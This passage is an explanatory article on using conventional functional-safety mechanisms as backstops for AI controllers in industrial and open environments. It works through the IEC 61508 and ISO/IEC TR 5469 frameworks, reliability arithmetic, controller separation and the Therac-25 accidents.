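# Conventional safety functions as a backstop for AI controllers in controlled and open environments

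## Safety functions, learned controllers and the two kinds of environment

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with systems that keep equipment from hurting people when something goes wrong, such as a switch that cuts the power to a saw when someone lifts its guard, or a valve that closes before a tank overfills. Most of these systems contain no artificial intelligence, but they have become important to AI because they let a factory run a machine under a controller that nobody knows how to verify. If the controller errs, a much simpler system stops the machine. This arrangement works well in some places and poorly in others, depending on both the equipment and the environment.

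### A robot cell

In one example, a robot arm lifts metal castings out of a bin and loads them into a machine tool. A neural network trained on camera images and recorded motions decides where the arm moves next. A fence encloses three sides of the cell. Workers bring in new bins through the fourth side, which has a light curtain, a row of infrared beams between two posts. When somebody breaks a beam, the curtain signals a safety controller, a small dedicated computer with a short, fixed program. The safety controller cuts the power to the arm's motors, and brakes clamp the joints. The network may keep issuing commands, but the motors have no current to carry them out.

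Engineers describe such a cell using terms from IEC 61508, the basic international standard for safety functions that rely on electrical, electronic or programmable parts. (For machines, *AI at work* (2021), a paper on AI risks and technical standards, singles out two narrower standards, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849.) The arm is the *equipment under control*. The network and the software around it form the *control system*, which the standard treats as separate from the equipment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, here the moving arm, and a *hazardous event* is one that may end in harm, here the arm moving while a person stands within its reach. A *safety function* brings the equipment to a *safe state*, or keeps it there, for one specified hazardous event. In a safe state the hazard cannot cause harm; in this cell, that means the arm has no power and its brakes are on. Machines that become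 safe when their power goes off are *fail-passive*, and a robot arm bolted to the floor is close to an ideal example.

Each safety function guards against only the one dangerous situation specified for it. The light curtain guards against a person reaching the arm through the opening, but not against a casting that slips from the gripper and flies over the fence. The plant needs another measure for that, perhaps a higher fence or a gripper that keeps its hold when the air supply fails. A safety function's *coverage* is the share of dangerous situations that it can catch by design.

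The standards grade a safety function's reliability but not its coverage. IEC 61508 has four *safety integrity levels*, SIL 1 to SIL 4, and ISO 13849 has five *performance levels*, PL a to PL e. In both, the permitted rate of dangerous failure falls as the grade rises. A plant engineer can tell from either grade how rarely a light curtain should fail on a *demand*, an occasion on which it has to act, but not whether the curtain is installed across the right opening.

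The neural network is a *learned component* because its behaviour comes from data rather than being written by engineers. It is also a *learned controller* because it decides what the machine does. The curtain and its safety controller carry out a *conventional safety function*, one that engineers build without machine learning and assess under the existing standards. This function is a *backstop* because it limits harm when the learned controller errs, without relying on that controller.

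### Three relations between AI and safety functions

Early advice on AI in dangerous machinery offered little beyond the backstop. In 2020 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published an overview of trustworthy AI, ISO/IEC TR 24028. For safety-critical functions, according to *AI at work*, it pointed only to classic safety functions such as light barriers. In January 2024 ISO and IEC published a fuller treatment, the technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually cited as TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it without deviations. TR 5469 takes its definitions of hazard, safety function and equipment under control from IEC 61508.

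TR 5469 covers three relations between AI and safety functions. In the first, AI works inside a safety function, as when a neural network detects people in a camera image and triggers the stop. In the second, a non-AI safety function protects equipment that an AI system controls. In the third, engineers use AI to design and develop safety functions. Every backstop, including the one in the robot cell, is an example of the second relation.

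Most of the text concerns the first. According to its introduction, the text is meant to help developers apply AI "as part of safety functions", and its long clause on testing and verification excludes AI that has no influence on a safety function. Michael Kindermann, who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs and works on the new rules, described industry's reasons for this emphasis in a mailing-list post, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025). He wrote that if he had to defend using AI in a safety function today, people would ask why he had taken the risk, but that one day he might instead have to explain why he had left out an AI system that would have prevented an accident.

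TR 5469 covers the second relation only briefly. It outlines a backup built with non-AI techniques, which may be an alternative controller or a power-off, and a supervision function that keeps the AI system's outputs within set limits. Most of the rest is in a single row of a table.

### Usage levels and technology classes

The table has two axes. The usage level, from A1 to D, describes where the AI is used in relation to the safety function. The technology class, from I to III, describes how far existing methods can establish that the AI has the properties that safety requires. Engineers can develop and review class I technology entirely under existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards are only partly sufficient, but engineers can identify additional methods to cover the rest. For class III, the standards are insufficient and engineers cannot identify methods that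 would fill the gap. One system may contain technology from several classes. The software libraries beneath a neural network can belong to class I, while deep learning models, according to TR 5469, are more likely to belong to class II or III.

| Usage level | Where the AI sits | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | Existing concepts apply | Existing concepts plus further requirements | No adequate methods known |
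| A2 | In the safety-related system, without automated decisions (diagnostics, for example) | Existing concepts apply | Existing concepts plus further requirements | No adequate methods known |
| B1 | Only in development, with automated decisions by the resulting function possible | Existing concepts apply | Existing concepts plus further requirements | No adequate methods known |
| B2 | Only in development, without automated decisions | Existing concepts apply | Existing concepts plus further requirements | No adequate methods known |
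| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect influence on it | Existing concepts apply | Existing concepts plus further requirements | No adequate methods known |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no influence on it | Existing concepts apply | Existing concepts apply | Existing concepts apply |

The robot cell belongs in the bottom row of the table, level D. Even if its network is class III and nobody can establish anything useful about its behaviour, the table gives the same method at this level as for a simple, fully documented program, which is to apply the risk reduction concepts of the existing standards. It gives no method for a class III network at any other level.

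The network's class does not matter here because the safety argument does not depend on the network. The hazardous event can cause harm only if the arm moves while a person is within reach. The safety function removes motor power whenever a person comes through the opening, so the arm stops whatever the network commands. How often this fails depends on the curtain, the safety controller, the power switches and the brakes, all of which engineers can analyse with the methods of IEC 61508. A footnote to the table applies the same reasoning to learning. At levels A1 to C the AI may learn only before deployment, while at level D it may continue to learn in operation. Such learning would invalidate any earlier proof about the network's behaviour, but the safety argument at level D does not rely on one.

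The bottom right-hand cell of the table contains the backstop idea and its main condition. Level D applies only if the AI has no impact on the safety function "due to sufficient segregation and behaviour control". The definition comes with an example of segregation, a software sandbox or hypervisor, but none of behaviour control, which is harder to achieve.

In the neighbouring row, TR 5469 gives as an example of level C an AI technique "that increases or decreases the demand rate placed on a safety system". A learned controller can easily do that. If the network in the robot cell keeps dropping castings, workers will walk in more often to pick them up, and the curtain will have to act more often. If the network drives the arm faster than before, the arm takes longer to stop, and a curtain at the old distance is too close. Read strictly, this moves the cell from level D to level C, where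 there are no adequate methods for a class III network. Leaving the AI out of the safety function's wiring diagram is therefore not enough for level D. The sensible remedy is to design the safety function for the worst that the controller could do to it, with a pessimistic demand rate and a speed limit that the network cannot alter.

A shipping example has the same ambiguity. When a ship takes on compressed hydrogen, a leak in an enclosed space can reach a flammable concentration, about 4 per cent in air. An emergency shutdown then closes the valves and stops the pumps. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) added a learned forecaster that estimates the size of a leak from early sensor readings and predicts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act before the shutdown does. They place the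 forecaster at level D because a conventional logic controller runs the shutdown independently. They had no data from a real ship's tank space and trained and tested the forecaster on releases in an open-ended rectangular channel. This hardly matters for the shutdown, which closes the valves whether or not the forecast is right.

Yet the forecaster is meant to make shutdowns rarer, and a change in the demand rate is the standard sign of level C. A falsely reassuring forecast could instead raise the rate by persuading operators to wait. The classification by Flehmig and colleagues is easiest to defend if the designers of the shutdown assumed from the start that every leak would reach the limit. Their case is also milder than the robot cell in one respect, because the forecaster only advises people, while the network in the cell moves the arm.

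### Two criticisms

*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* reviews a draft of TR 5469. André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, of the German social accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, wrote it for the newsletter of KAN, a German body for occupational safety and standardization. They object that the usage levels rank AI by its possible influence on a safety function and ignore the risk posed by the whole system and its application. They also find it odd that the technology classes depend only on compliance with functional safety standards, and not on a technology's actual features, when the report was written because those standards did not cover AI. The published edition has a note describing such features as highly relevant to the classification, but it keeps the two axes they criticized.

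At level D their first objection is somewhat weaker, because the ordinary hazard analysis takes account of the application's risk. A plant that uses the same network to control a small arm and a heavy press will require a higher SIL or PL for the press. But even a high SIL does not make up for a safety function that covers too few of the hazards. Suppose a delivery robot on a pavement has a conventional emergency stop button on its back. The robot's network is not part of the button's circuit and cannot interfere with it, so by the wording of the levels the robot is at level D, like the fenced arm. The button would help a bystander who was near it and saw the danger coming, but it would cover hardly any of the other ways the robot could hurt someone. The existing concepts that the table calls for can reduce risk only where somebody has specified the hazardous events and found functions that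 catch them, and a system can be at level D without anyone having done so.

The second criticism concerns the architecture in TR 5469. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, reads the report as describing AI in two parts: a model that holds knowledge, and a conventional algorithm that queries the model and returns something like a prediction. He compares this with adaptive control, in which a neural network adjusts or issues commands to a vehicle as it moves. NASA tested such a controller in the early 2000s on a modified F-15 fighter, with the aim of letting a pilot keep flying normally after losing some of the control surfaces. An adaptive controller sends commands to actuators and gets feedback from the vehicle's motion. It contains the learned network and is one of the main influences on whether the vehicle is safe. Ladkin concludes that the architecture in TR 5469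 does not fit these systems and that the report's publication will leave their safety poorly addressed.

Ladkin is right that a description built around predictions suits a learned controller badly, but part of his complaint is out of date. The passages he quotes differ from the published clause, which refers to a model and its parameters and places the safety-relevant knowledge in the parameters. The published edition also includes a pattern in which a non-AI function limits the output of an "intelligent control" before it takes effect. This is close to Ladkin's recommendation to put safety functions between the adaptive controller and the actuators. The light curtain acts at the same point, by cutting the power that would turn commands into motion. An important difference is that Ladkin presumes the safety function would take its inputs from the controller's model of the world, whereas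 the curtain uses its own beams.

### The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440

A technical report contains guidance but no requirements, although Ladkin observes that courts tend to treat such documents as evidence of how the profession sees its own practice. The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples of application. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint working group is writing it, with experts from the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee responsible for functional safety.

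All three relations remain in the drafts. According to DIN's project notice, *Artificial intelligence*, the scope of the first part includes safety functions based on "non-AI technology" that protect "a system using AI technology". This category is a little wider than the "AI controlled equipment" of TR 5469, and requirements apply to it.

The specification is still unfinished. The comment period on the committee draft of its third part closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Reynolds & Moore's notice for its 30 June 2026 webinar *ISO/IEC TS 22440 Inside the Standard*, with a voting member of the working group as speaker, said the content might still change. In October 2026 Flehmig and colleagues described the specification as under development and used TR 5469 for their own design. Anyone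 building a backstop today therefore works with that older report and the conventional standards behind it.

### Controlled and open environments

The safety functions described so far work because the robot cell has a fence with one entrance, the ways the arm can injure a person are known, and cutting the power makes the arm harmless. In a *controlled environment*, the operator decides who and what may enter and can specify the hazards in advance. In an *open environment*, such as a public street, the operator can do neither. Three tests distinguish the two in practice.

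If the operator can keep people out, a learned controller can fail often without hurting anyone. Ladkin makes this point about early self-driving vehicles, whose developers could contain upsets by excluding people and controlling the boundary. No vehicle finished the 2004 off-road race run by the American defence agency DARPA, a record that would have been unacceptable among pedestrians. A year later, five vehicles completed a 212-kilometre course.

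One test is whether engineers can list the hazards. This follows from the definition of a safety function, which refers to one specified hazardous event. If engineers cannot specify the event, they cannot specify the function or assign it a SIL. TR 5469 says that for AI in complex surroundings, vague specifications undermine even the definition of a tolerable level of safety, and incompletely defined environments bring a kind of uncertainty "beyond the scope of current functional safety assessments". The passage concerns AI, but a conventional function also needs a specification.

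*Is a safe state always within reach?* A backstop needs a safe state to put the machine in, and must be able to get it there in time from any condition in which the backstop may have to act. TR 5469 raises this issue for moving systems, which inertia or instability can carry into danger after a backup has taken over. NASA's fighter shows that the answer to this question can differ from the answer to the question of entry. It flew over thinly populated desert, so there were few people below to hurt. But an aircraft has no equivalent of cutting the power, and Ladkin puts the possible crash sites tens of kilometres from where an upset occurs in the air.

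Five familiar places come out as follows.

| Place | Who may enter? | Can engineers list the hazards? | Is a safe state always within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced robot cell | The operator decides | Yes, until someone changes the cell | Yes, for an arm with brakes |
| Shared warehouse | The operator decides, but staff and machines use the same floor | Mostly; layouts and loads change | Nearly always; a raised load is an awkward exception |
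| Mine with driverless trucks | The operator decides, across a very large site | Mostly; weather and ground conditions add to the list | Usually, after a long braking distance |
| Motorway | The authorities exclude pedestrians, but the vehicle's operator cannot choose the other drivers | Partly; debris, animals and wrong-way drivers remain | Often not, since a stopped car in a fast lane is a hazard itself |
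| City street | Almost anyone | No | Often, at low speed, but it depends on where the vehicle stops |

The first three environments are controlled and the last two are open, but one environment can do better than another on some tests and worse on others. A motorway does better than a city street on the first two tests because it has no pedestrians or crossings and its traffic mostly flows one way. It does worse on the third. A slow vehicle in town can usually stop within a few metres and do little harm by standing still, while one that stops in a motorway lane could be hit from behind. The warehouse differs from the cell because its operator knows everybody in the building but still cannot assume that the floor around a machine is empty. A function that stops everything whenever a person comes near would therefore stop the work too.

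The third test also depends on the machine. If a two-legged robot replaces the arm in the cell, the fence, the curtain and the list of people with access can all stay the same, but the robot falls over when its power is cut.

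## How much risk a backstop can remove

If a machine can reach a safe state, the remaining risk depends on how often the learned controller makes a dangerous error, what share of those errors the safety function covers, and how often the function fails when it has to act. Engineers can usually estimate the function's reliability, but they seldom know the controller's error rate. Not knowing that rate hardly matters in some designs, but in others it makes the risk calculation unreliable.

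The calculation treats the controller's dangerous errors as demands on the safety function. Suppose a neural network controls the flow of solvent into a tank and sometimes leaves the inlet open too long. The level rises until a separate float switch shuts a second valve. The switch responds the same way whether a worn valve, an inattentive operator or a badly trained network caused the rise, so its designer needs to know only how many such rises to expect in a year.

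Demands are counted slightly differently for the robot cell, because the light curtain stops the arm whenever someone enters, even if the network would have kept it still. Counting every entry as a demand means assuming that the arm would otherwise have hit the person each time. This is pessimistic, but the designer does not have to guess what the network would have done.

### Low demand and high demand

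IEC 61508 measures reliability in two ways, depending on how often the safety function has to act. A function is in *low-demand mode* if demands come no more than once a year, and in *high-demand mode* if they come more often. In *continuous mode*, it keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation. Low-demand mode uses the average *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the chance that the function fails when it has to act. High-demand and continuous modes use the *average frequency of dangerous failure per hour* (PFH). The testing company Intertek (2026) reproduces the bands for each SIL from the 2010 edition. The last column of the table below converts the PFH to a yearly figure.

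| SIL | PFD (low demand) | PFH (high or continuous demand) | Dangerous failures per year at that PFH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 0.009 to 0.09 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 0.0009 to 0.009 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 0.00009 to 0.0009 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 0.000009 to 0.00009 |

There are two measures because of how people discover that a safety function has failed. A low-demand function may sit idle for years. If its valve sticks open, nobody notices until a technician carries out a *proof test*, a periodic check for hidden faults, or until a demand comes and the valve does not close. For a simple function, let μ be the rate of hidden dangerous failures and τ the time between proof tests. A failure goes unnoticed for half of τ on average, so the PFD, the fraction of time the function is out of action, is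 μτ/2. With λ demands a year, accidents happen at a rate of λ times the PFD, or λμτ/2.

This formula overestimates accidents when demands greatly outnumber tests. With one test and a hundred demands a year, it predicts fifty accidents for every failure of the function. But the first accident exposes the failure, and the plant repairs the function before restarting. Each failure can therefore cause at most one accident, so the accident rate cannot exceed μ however often demands come. *Hazardous event rate*, a post on the engineering blog of the chip maker Analog Devices, gives the same limit and the example of a PFH of 10⁻⁶ an hour, which means a hazardous event roughly once a century. At high demand rates, engineers can use the failure frequency directly, without knowing λ.

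The two calculations agree when λτ/2 equals one, or two demands per test interval. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) describes a criterion of this kind in the 1998 edition of IEC 61508, which counted a function as high-demand if demands came more than twice as often as proof tests. Ed Marszal of the consultancy Kenexis calls today's threshold of one demand a year technically wrong and argues that the testing frequency should decide the mode. The dispute makes little difference to a function that technicians test every year. If they test it every five years, the low-demand formula starts to overstate the accident rate at 0.4 demands a year, well below the official threshold.

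IEC 61511, the version of the standard for process plants, allows either measure in high-demand mode and gives no guidance on choosing between them. Lundteigen and colleagues compare the two for a drum that collects gas vented from equipment to relieve pressure. When the drum's pressure gets too high, a safety function opens the outlet to a flare. If the safety function fails, a mechanical device opens at a slightly higher pressure. The target is at most one hazardous event in 10,000 years. At two demands a year, the safety function needs a PFD of 0.005, which is SIL 2, and 3.6 proof tests a year. At twenty demands a year, it needs a PFD of 0.0005, which is SIL 3, and 36 tests. A target ten times stricter would require 359 tests a year, which they consider unrealistic, partly because so much testing would wear out the equipment.

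The required PFH, by contrast, is the same at every demand rate. Their figures imply a limit of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour for the original target. The failure rates they assume for the sensor, logic and valve add up to 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, so the plant would still need better parts or a second valve.

### When dangerous errors are rare

Let λ now be the number of dangerous errors that the controller makes in a year, each of which will cause harm unless something intervenes. The safety function covers a share *c* of them. The remaining share, 1 − *c*, causes harm however reliable the function is, because its designers did not build it to respond to those errors. Among the covered errors, the function fails to act with a probability *p*, its PFD. Adding the two gives the yearly rate of harm:

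*h* = λ[(1 − *c*) + *c*·*p*]

Coverage in this formula has to be the share of the controller's errors that the safety function covers, not the share of listed hazards. A function that covers nineteen of twenty listed hazards still has poor coverage if the remaining one accounts for half of the controller's errors.

The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any real plant. They are all based on one dangerous error every two years, so λ is 0.5 per year.

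| Coverage *c* | PFD *p* | Harm per year *h* | Average time between harmful events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 1,000 years |
| 0.999 | 0.0001 | 0.00055 | 1,800 years |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.0055 | 180 years |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0505 | 20 years |
| 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.0500 | 20 years |

At 90 per cent coverage, making the function ten times more reliable reduces harm by less than 1 per cent, because nearly all the harm comes from the one error in ten that the function does not cover. Raising coverage from 90 to 99 per cent with the same hardware cuts harm to about a ninth. Even at 99.9 per cent coverage, uncovered errors cause half of the remaining harm in the first row, so the tenfold lower PFD in the next row does not quite halve the total.

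The formula also implies that a backstop can reduce harm by at most a factor of 1/(1 − *c*), which is ten at 90 per cent coverage. A function with full coverage would achieve the same reduction with a PFD of 0.1, at the weakest end of SIL 1. A plant that installs a SIL 3 function where it misses one dangerous error in ten therefore gets slightly less protection than a SIL 1 function with full coverage would provide, even though the hardware's SIL 3 certificate is correct.

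### When dangerous errors are frequent

For covered errors, high demand makes the controller's error rate almost irrelevant. A PFH of one in a million per hour comes to about 0.009 dangerous failures a year, since a year has 8,760 hours. If the network in the tank example lets the level rise too far a thousand times a year, the float switch will shut the valve a thousand times, and the tank will overflow about once in 114 years at worst. At ten minutes for each restart, the plant would lose some 167 hours of production annually. A bad controller in this position mainly costs money, and the owner has every reason to replace it. (Stops without any hazard cost money too, and in public places they can cause worse problems.)

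Real safety functions can do much better. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens emergency-stop design in which the sensing part has a PFH of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the logic 5 × 10⁻⁹. Together they give one dangerous failure in roughly 19,000 years, not counting failures of the switches that cut the power.

Such figures cover failures of parts, not mistakes in the design. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), engineers cannot in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, such as those caused by errors in the specification or the software. The standard allows them to treat the target as met if they have followed all of its requirements. The lowest figure they may claim for any single safety system is a PFD of 10⁻⁵ or a PFH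 of 10⁻⁹. A figure of one failure in 19,000 years is best read as evidence that the hardware will not be the main problem.

Machine builders usually work in high-demand mode. The main body of IEC's machinery standard, IEC 62061, covers functions in high or continuous demand, and IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a set of guidelines for such functions, excludes low demand. This suits learned controllers because a builder who designs for frequent demands does not have to predict how often the network will err.

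Incomplete coverage is even more damaging here than at low demand. The harm rate is then at most λ(1 − *c*) plus the PFH, so the controller's error rate λ still multiplies the uncovered fraction. With a thousand errors a year and 99.9 per cent coverage, one error a year is uncovered, which is over a hundred times the contribution of the safety function's own failures at a PFH of one in a million per hour. An error-prone controller is tolerable only if the list of hazards is complete, or so nearly complete that the thousand errors almost never include one that leads to an unlisted hazard.

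Multiplying λ by *p* also assumes that the function is no more likely to fail when the controller errs. A shared cause, such as a voltage surge that upsets both, would break that assumption. The stop also has to finish in time. If a light curtain trips as designed but the arm takes another half-second to stop, the person may still be hurt, even though the function has not failed in the sense that PFH measures. This case counts as missing coverage in the harm rate.

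The PFH of an electronic part barely depends on how often the part acts, but the PFH of a contactor, the heavy switch that cuts motor power, does because contactors wear out with use. Ding and colleagues note that engineers calculate a contactor's expected time to dangerous failure from the number of switching cycles it can survive. A network that trips the safety function fifty times a day uses up those cycles much faster than one that trips it once a month. The designer should calculate the PFH for the highest plausible number of stops, and the plant should schedule contactor replacements for that same number.

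### What designers may claim for the controller

A plant that relies on a low-demand function needs a figure for λ, and the standards restrict the figure it may use. IEC 61508-1 lets a control system stay outside the category of safety-related systems only under certain conditions, and Omron's help page *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System ...* reprints IEC's own summary of them. The designer has to assume a rate of more than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, demonstrate that the system achieves the assumed rate, determine all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes, and keep the control system separate from and independent of every safety-related system.

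A rate of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour is about 0.09 a year, or one in eleven years. It is also the upper limit of SIL 1 in high-demand mode, so anyone who claims a lower rate for a controller is claiming the performance of a safety function and has to develop the controller to the standard for safety functions.

IEC 61511 applies the same floor to process plants. According to Kenexis, the sentence that sets it is probably the most argued-over in the standard, because a team that assumes a lower failure rate turns an ordinary control loop into a SIL 1 controller, often without intending to. A team may also want credit for the control system as a layer of protection, for example when it closes an inlet at high level. Kenexis limits this credit to a risk reduction factor of ten, which means catching nine demands in ten. Under the machinery guidelines in IEC's 2023 document, the ordinary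 control system does not count as risk reduction.

These limits apply to conventional controllers with decades of operating records, and a learned controller may not qualify even for them. The rate of 0.5 errors a year used above is more than five times the floor, so the floor does not rule it out. But the designer still has to demonstrate that rate, and a plausible estimate from the development team is not enough.

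One way to estimate the rate of dangerous errors is to run the controller and count them. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.5 a year, a designer needs about six machine-years without a dangerous error. For the floor of 10⁻⁵ an hour, it takes about 34 machine-years, which a hundred identical machines would accumulate in four months. This is quite feasible for a large fleet, and much easier than proving the far lower rates that people would want from a controller with no backstop. The method works only if all the machines run the same version of the network in the conditions where it will be used, and if somebody can recognize a dangerous error even when the safety function prevents the accident.

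Nobody can list all the ways a large network may go wrong, but a designer can meet the requirement to determine foreseeable failure modes by assuming that the network may at any time issue any command the actuators can carry out. The list of failure modes then depends on the actuators, not the network. In the tank example, the list is short because the network can only open or close the inlet, and the float switch covers the dangerous case. For a robot arm with six joints and a choice of tools, the list is much longer and includes throwing objects.

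If the AI controller's error rate λ has not been demonstrated, a designer should assume frequent errors and assess the safety function by its PFH. This addresses only the hazards the function covers. The uncovered hazards still contribute λ(1 − *c*), which is unknown because λ is unknown, and no standard gives a default λ that a designer could safely assume.

Developing the learned controller itself as a safety-related system is rarely an alternative. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act ...* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) notes that the software part of IEC 61508 does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above. The draft scope of the third edition, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, is more open and allows class I technology, as well as class II with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. It makes no such provision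 for class III, which may include many deep networks.

### Retraining the controller

A demonstrated error rate applies only to the version of the controller that was tested. Conventional control software also changes, but engineers can usually trace which functions a change affects. Retraining a network can alter its response to any input, including inputs unrelated to the reason for retraining. The introduction to TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) warns that as a model learns from more and more familiar cases, it may drift away from rare but real ones. A network could therefore get better at the routine work its owners judge it on while getting worse in the unusual situations that produce demands on the safety function.

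Suppose an update raises the rate of dangerous errors in the tank example from 0.5 to 5 a year. Ten times as many uncovered errors now get through, and the float switch moves from low-demand to high-demand mode even though the switch itself hasn't changed. The change of mode can also make the hardware inadequate. As Lundteigen and colleagues explain, IEC 61511 allows a SIL 2 function in low-demand mode to depend on a single component, but in high-demand mode the function must keep working after any one component fails. A software update to the controller could therefore require the plant to install a second valve. On a strict reading, the update also moves the controller from usage level D to level C.

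Retraining can also change the coverage, because *c* depends on which errors the controller makes. In the cell with 0.5 dangerous errors a year, coverage of 0.999 and a PFD of 0.001, harm occurs about once in a thousand years. A retrained network might make only 0.3 dangerous errors a year, but 0.05 of these could be of a new kind that the safety function does not cover, such as gripping a casting in a way that lets it fly off at speed. Harm would then occur about once in twenty years, fifty times as often as before, even though the controller makes 40 per cent fewer dangerous errors.

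Plants can guard against part of this by treating every retraining as a modification, reassessing the hazards and the assumed demand rate, and counting demands afterwards. At an assumed rate of 0.5 a year, three demands in one year would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time, so they would justify an investigation. An early period without demands is weaker evidence that the rate has not risen, because even at a true rate of 5 a year, the chance of no demand in the first three months would be better than one in four. And because the record of stops contains only errors that the safety function covers, it would show an improvement in the cell with the flying castings.

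## Keeping the safety function separate from the learned controller

The harm formula holds only if the controller's errors and the safety function's failures are unrelated. A single fault that makes the network overfill the solvent tank and also disables the float switch leaves the tank unprotected. To remove such faults, designers have to separate the two systems at every point between the sensor and the valve.

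### From the sensor to the valve

In the tank example, the network gets its readings from a level transmitter, while the safety function uses a separate float switch. If the plant used the transmitter for both to save money, a single fault could defeat the protection: with the transmitter stuck at half full, the network would keep filling the tank and the safety function would get no signal to stop it. The safety function therefore needs its own sensor, preferably one that works on a different principle, since the same solvent could foul two identical transmitters.

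Designers do not always give the safety function its own sensors. In the ship-fuelling system described by Flehmig and colleagues, the AI forecaster and the emergency shutdown can use the same sensor inputs. A fault in the forecaster cannot affect the shutdown, but a hydrogen sensor that reads too low would give both of them wrong data. This is tolerable because the forecaster only advises people. A learned controller acting on the same false reading could create the hazard itself.

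The safety function's logic should run where the learned controller cannot slow it down or overwrite it. This is easy for a float switch wired straight to a valve, which has almost no logic. If the function shares a processor with the controller, it depends on a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated parts. The hypervisor needs the same SIL as the safety function.

The safety function also needs final authority over the actuator. In the tank, the second valve is in series with the inlet valve, so closing either one stops the flow, and the network cannot reopen the second. A cheaper design would send a request to the control software to close the inlet valve, which would work in most tests but fail whenever the software had crashed.

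The controller may read the state of the safety function, and usually should, so that it stops issuing commands to a machine without power. It must not be able to change that state. Letting a network raise the trip level is obviously dangerous, but a remote update service or a reset command can also give it write access. If the network in the robot cell could restart the arm after a stop, it might do so while somebody stood between the light curtain and the arm, where they would no longer break any beam.

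Losing a shared power supply is harmless if it leads to the safe state, as when a spring closes a valve that electric current was holding open. A voltage surge is more dangerous because it can weld a relay contact shut and corrupt the computer running the network at the same moment. A shared clock can defeat a watchdog, a timer that stops the machine when the controller stops sending signals. If the clock freezes, the controller stops sending signals, but the timer never runs out. An error in shared data can mislead both systems. If they read the height of a 2.5-metre tank from the same file, and someone has typed 5.2, both will treat a full tank as half empty.

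### The common-cause factor

Engineers face the same problem inside a safety function when they install two devices so that either can do the job. They describe it with the *common-cause factor* β, the share of one device's dangerous failures that disable the other at the same time. Take two valves in series, each with a PFD *p* of 0.01. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail on about one demand in 10,000. Allowing for common causes, the PFD of the pair is roughly

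PFD ≈ β·*p* + ((1 − β)·*p*)²

With β at 5 per cent, an illustrative value, this comes to 0.0005 + 0.00009, or about one failure in 1,700 demands. The second valve has improved the PFD by a factor of 17 instead of 100. A third identical valve would only reduce it to about 0.0005, because nearly all the remaining failures have a common cause. No number of identical valves can improve on the PFD of a single valve by more than a factor of 1/β, which is 20 here. Reducing β to 1 per cent, perhaps by using a different make of valve on a separate air supply, would give two valves a PFD of 0.0002, lower than any number of valves could achieve with β at 5 per cent.

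A single cause can also produce a dangerous error in the controller and disable the safety function. If this happens in a fraction *s* of the controller's dangerous errors, the function fails on roughly *p* + *s* of its demands, where *p* is its probability of failure on demand (PFD) from unrelated causes. With full coverage, 0.5 dangerous errors a year and a PFD of 0.001, harm occurs about once in 2,000 years if the failures are unrelated, but about once in 180 years if *s* is 1 per cent.

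Learned controllers have slightly different shared causes of failure. A conventional control loop often errs because a part has broken. A network can err with every part working, because an image looks unlike anything in its training data. Such an image has no effect on a float switch, but it may well mislead a second network trained on similar data. One architecture in TR 5469, as Flehmig and colleagues summarize it, uses redundant learned components and takes a vote of their outputs. Two networks may have a high β even on separate computers with separate power supplies, so voting is a weak substitute for a conventional safety function.

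### The Therac-25

The best-known case of a manufacturer giving up this separation is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine with no AI, built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together its history from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. For electrons, it used a weak beam that magnets spread over the treatment area. For X-rays, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target, and a filter evened out and weakened the resulting rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. The worst hazardous event was therefore easy to specify as the strong beam coming on while the turntable is in the wrong position.

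An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks, which block an action until a condition is met, and independent circuits to monitor the electron beam. It inherited its interlocks from a machine that could run without a computer. AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

Eleven Therac-25s went into use, and six patients received massive overdoses from them between June 1985 and January 1987. A single treatment is typically about 200 rads. A hospital physicist estimated that the first victim, who lost a breast and the use of her arm, had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads.

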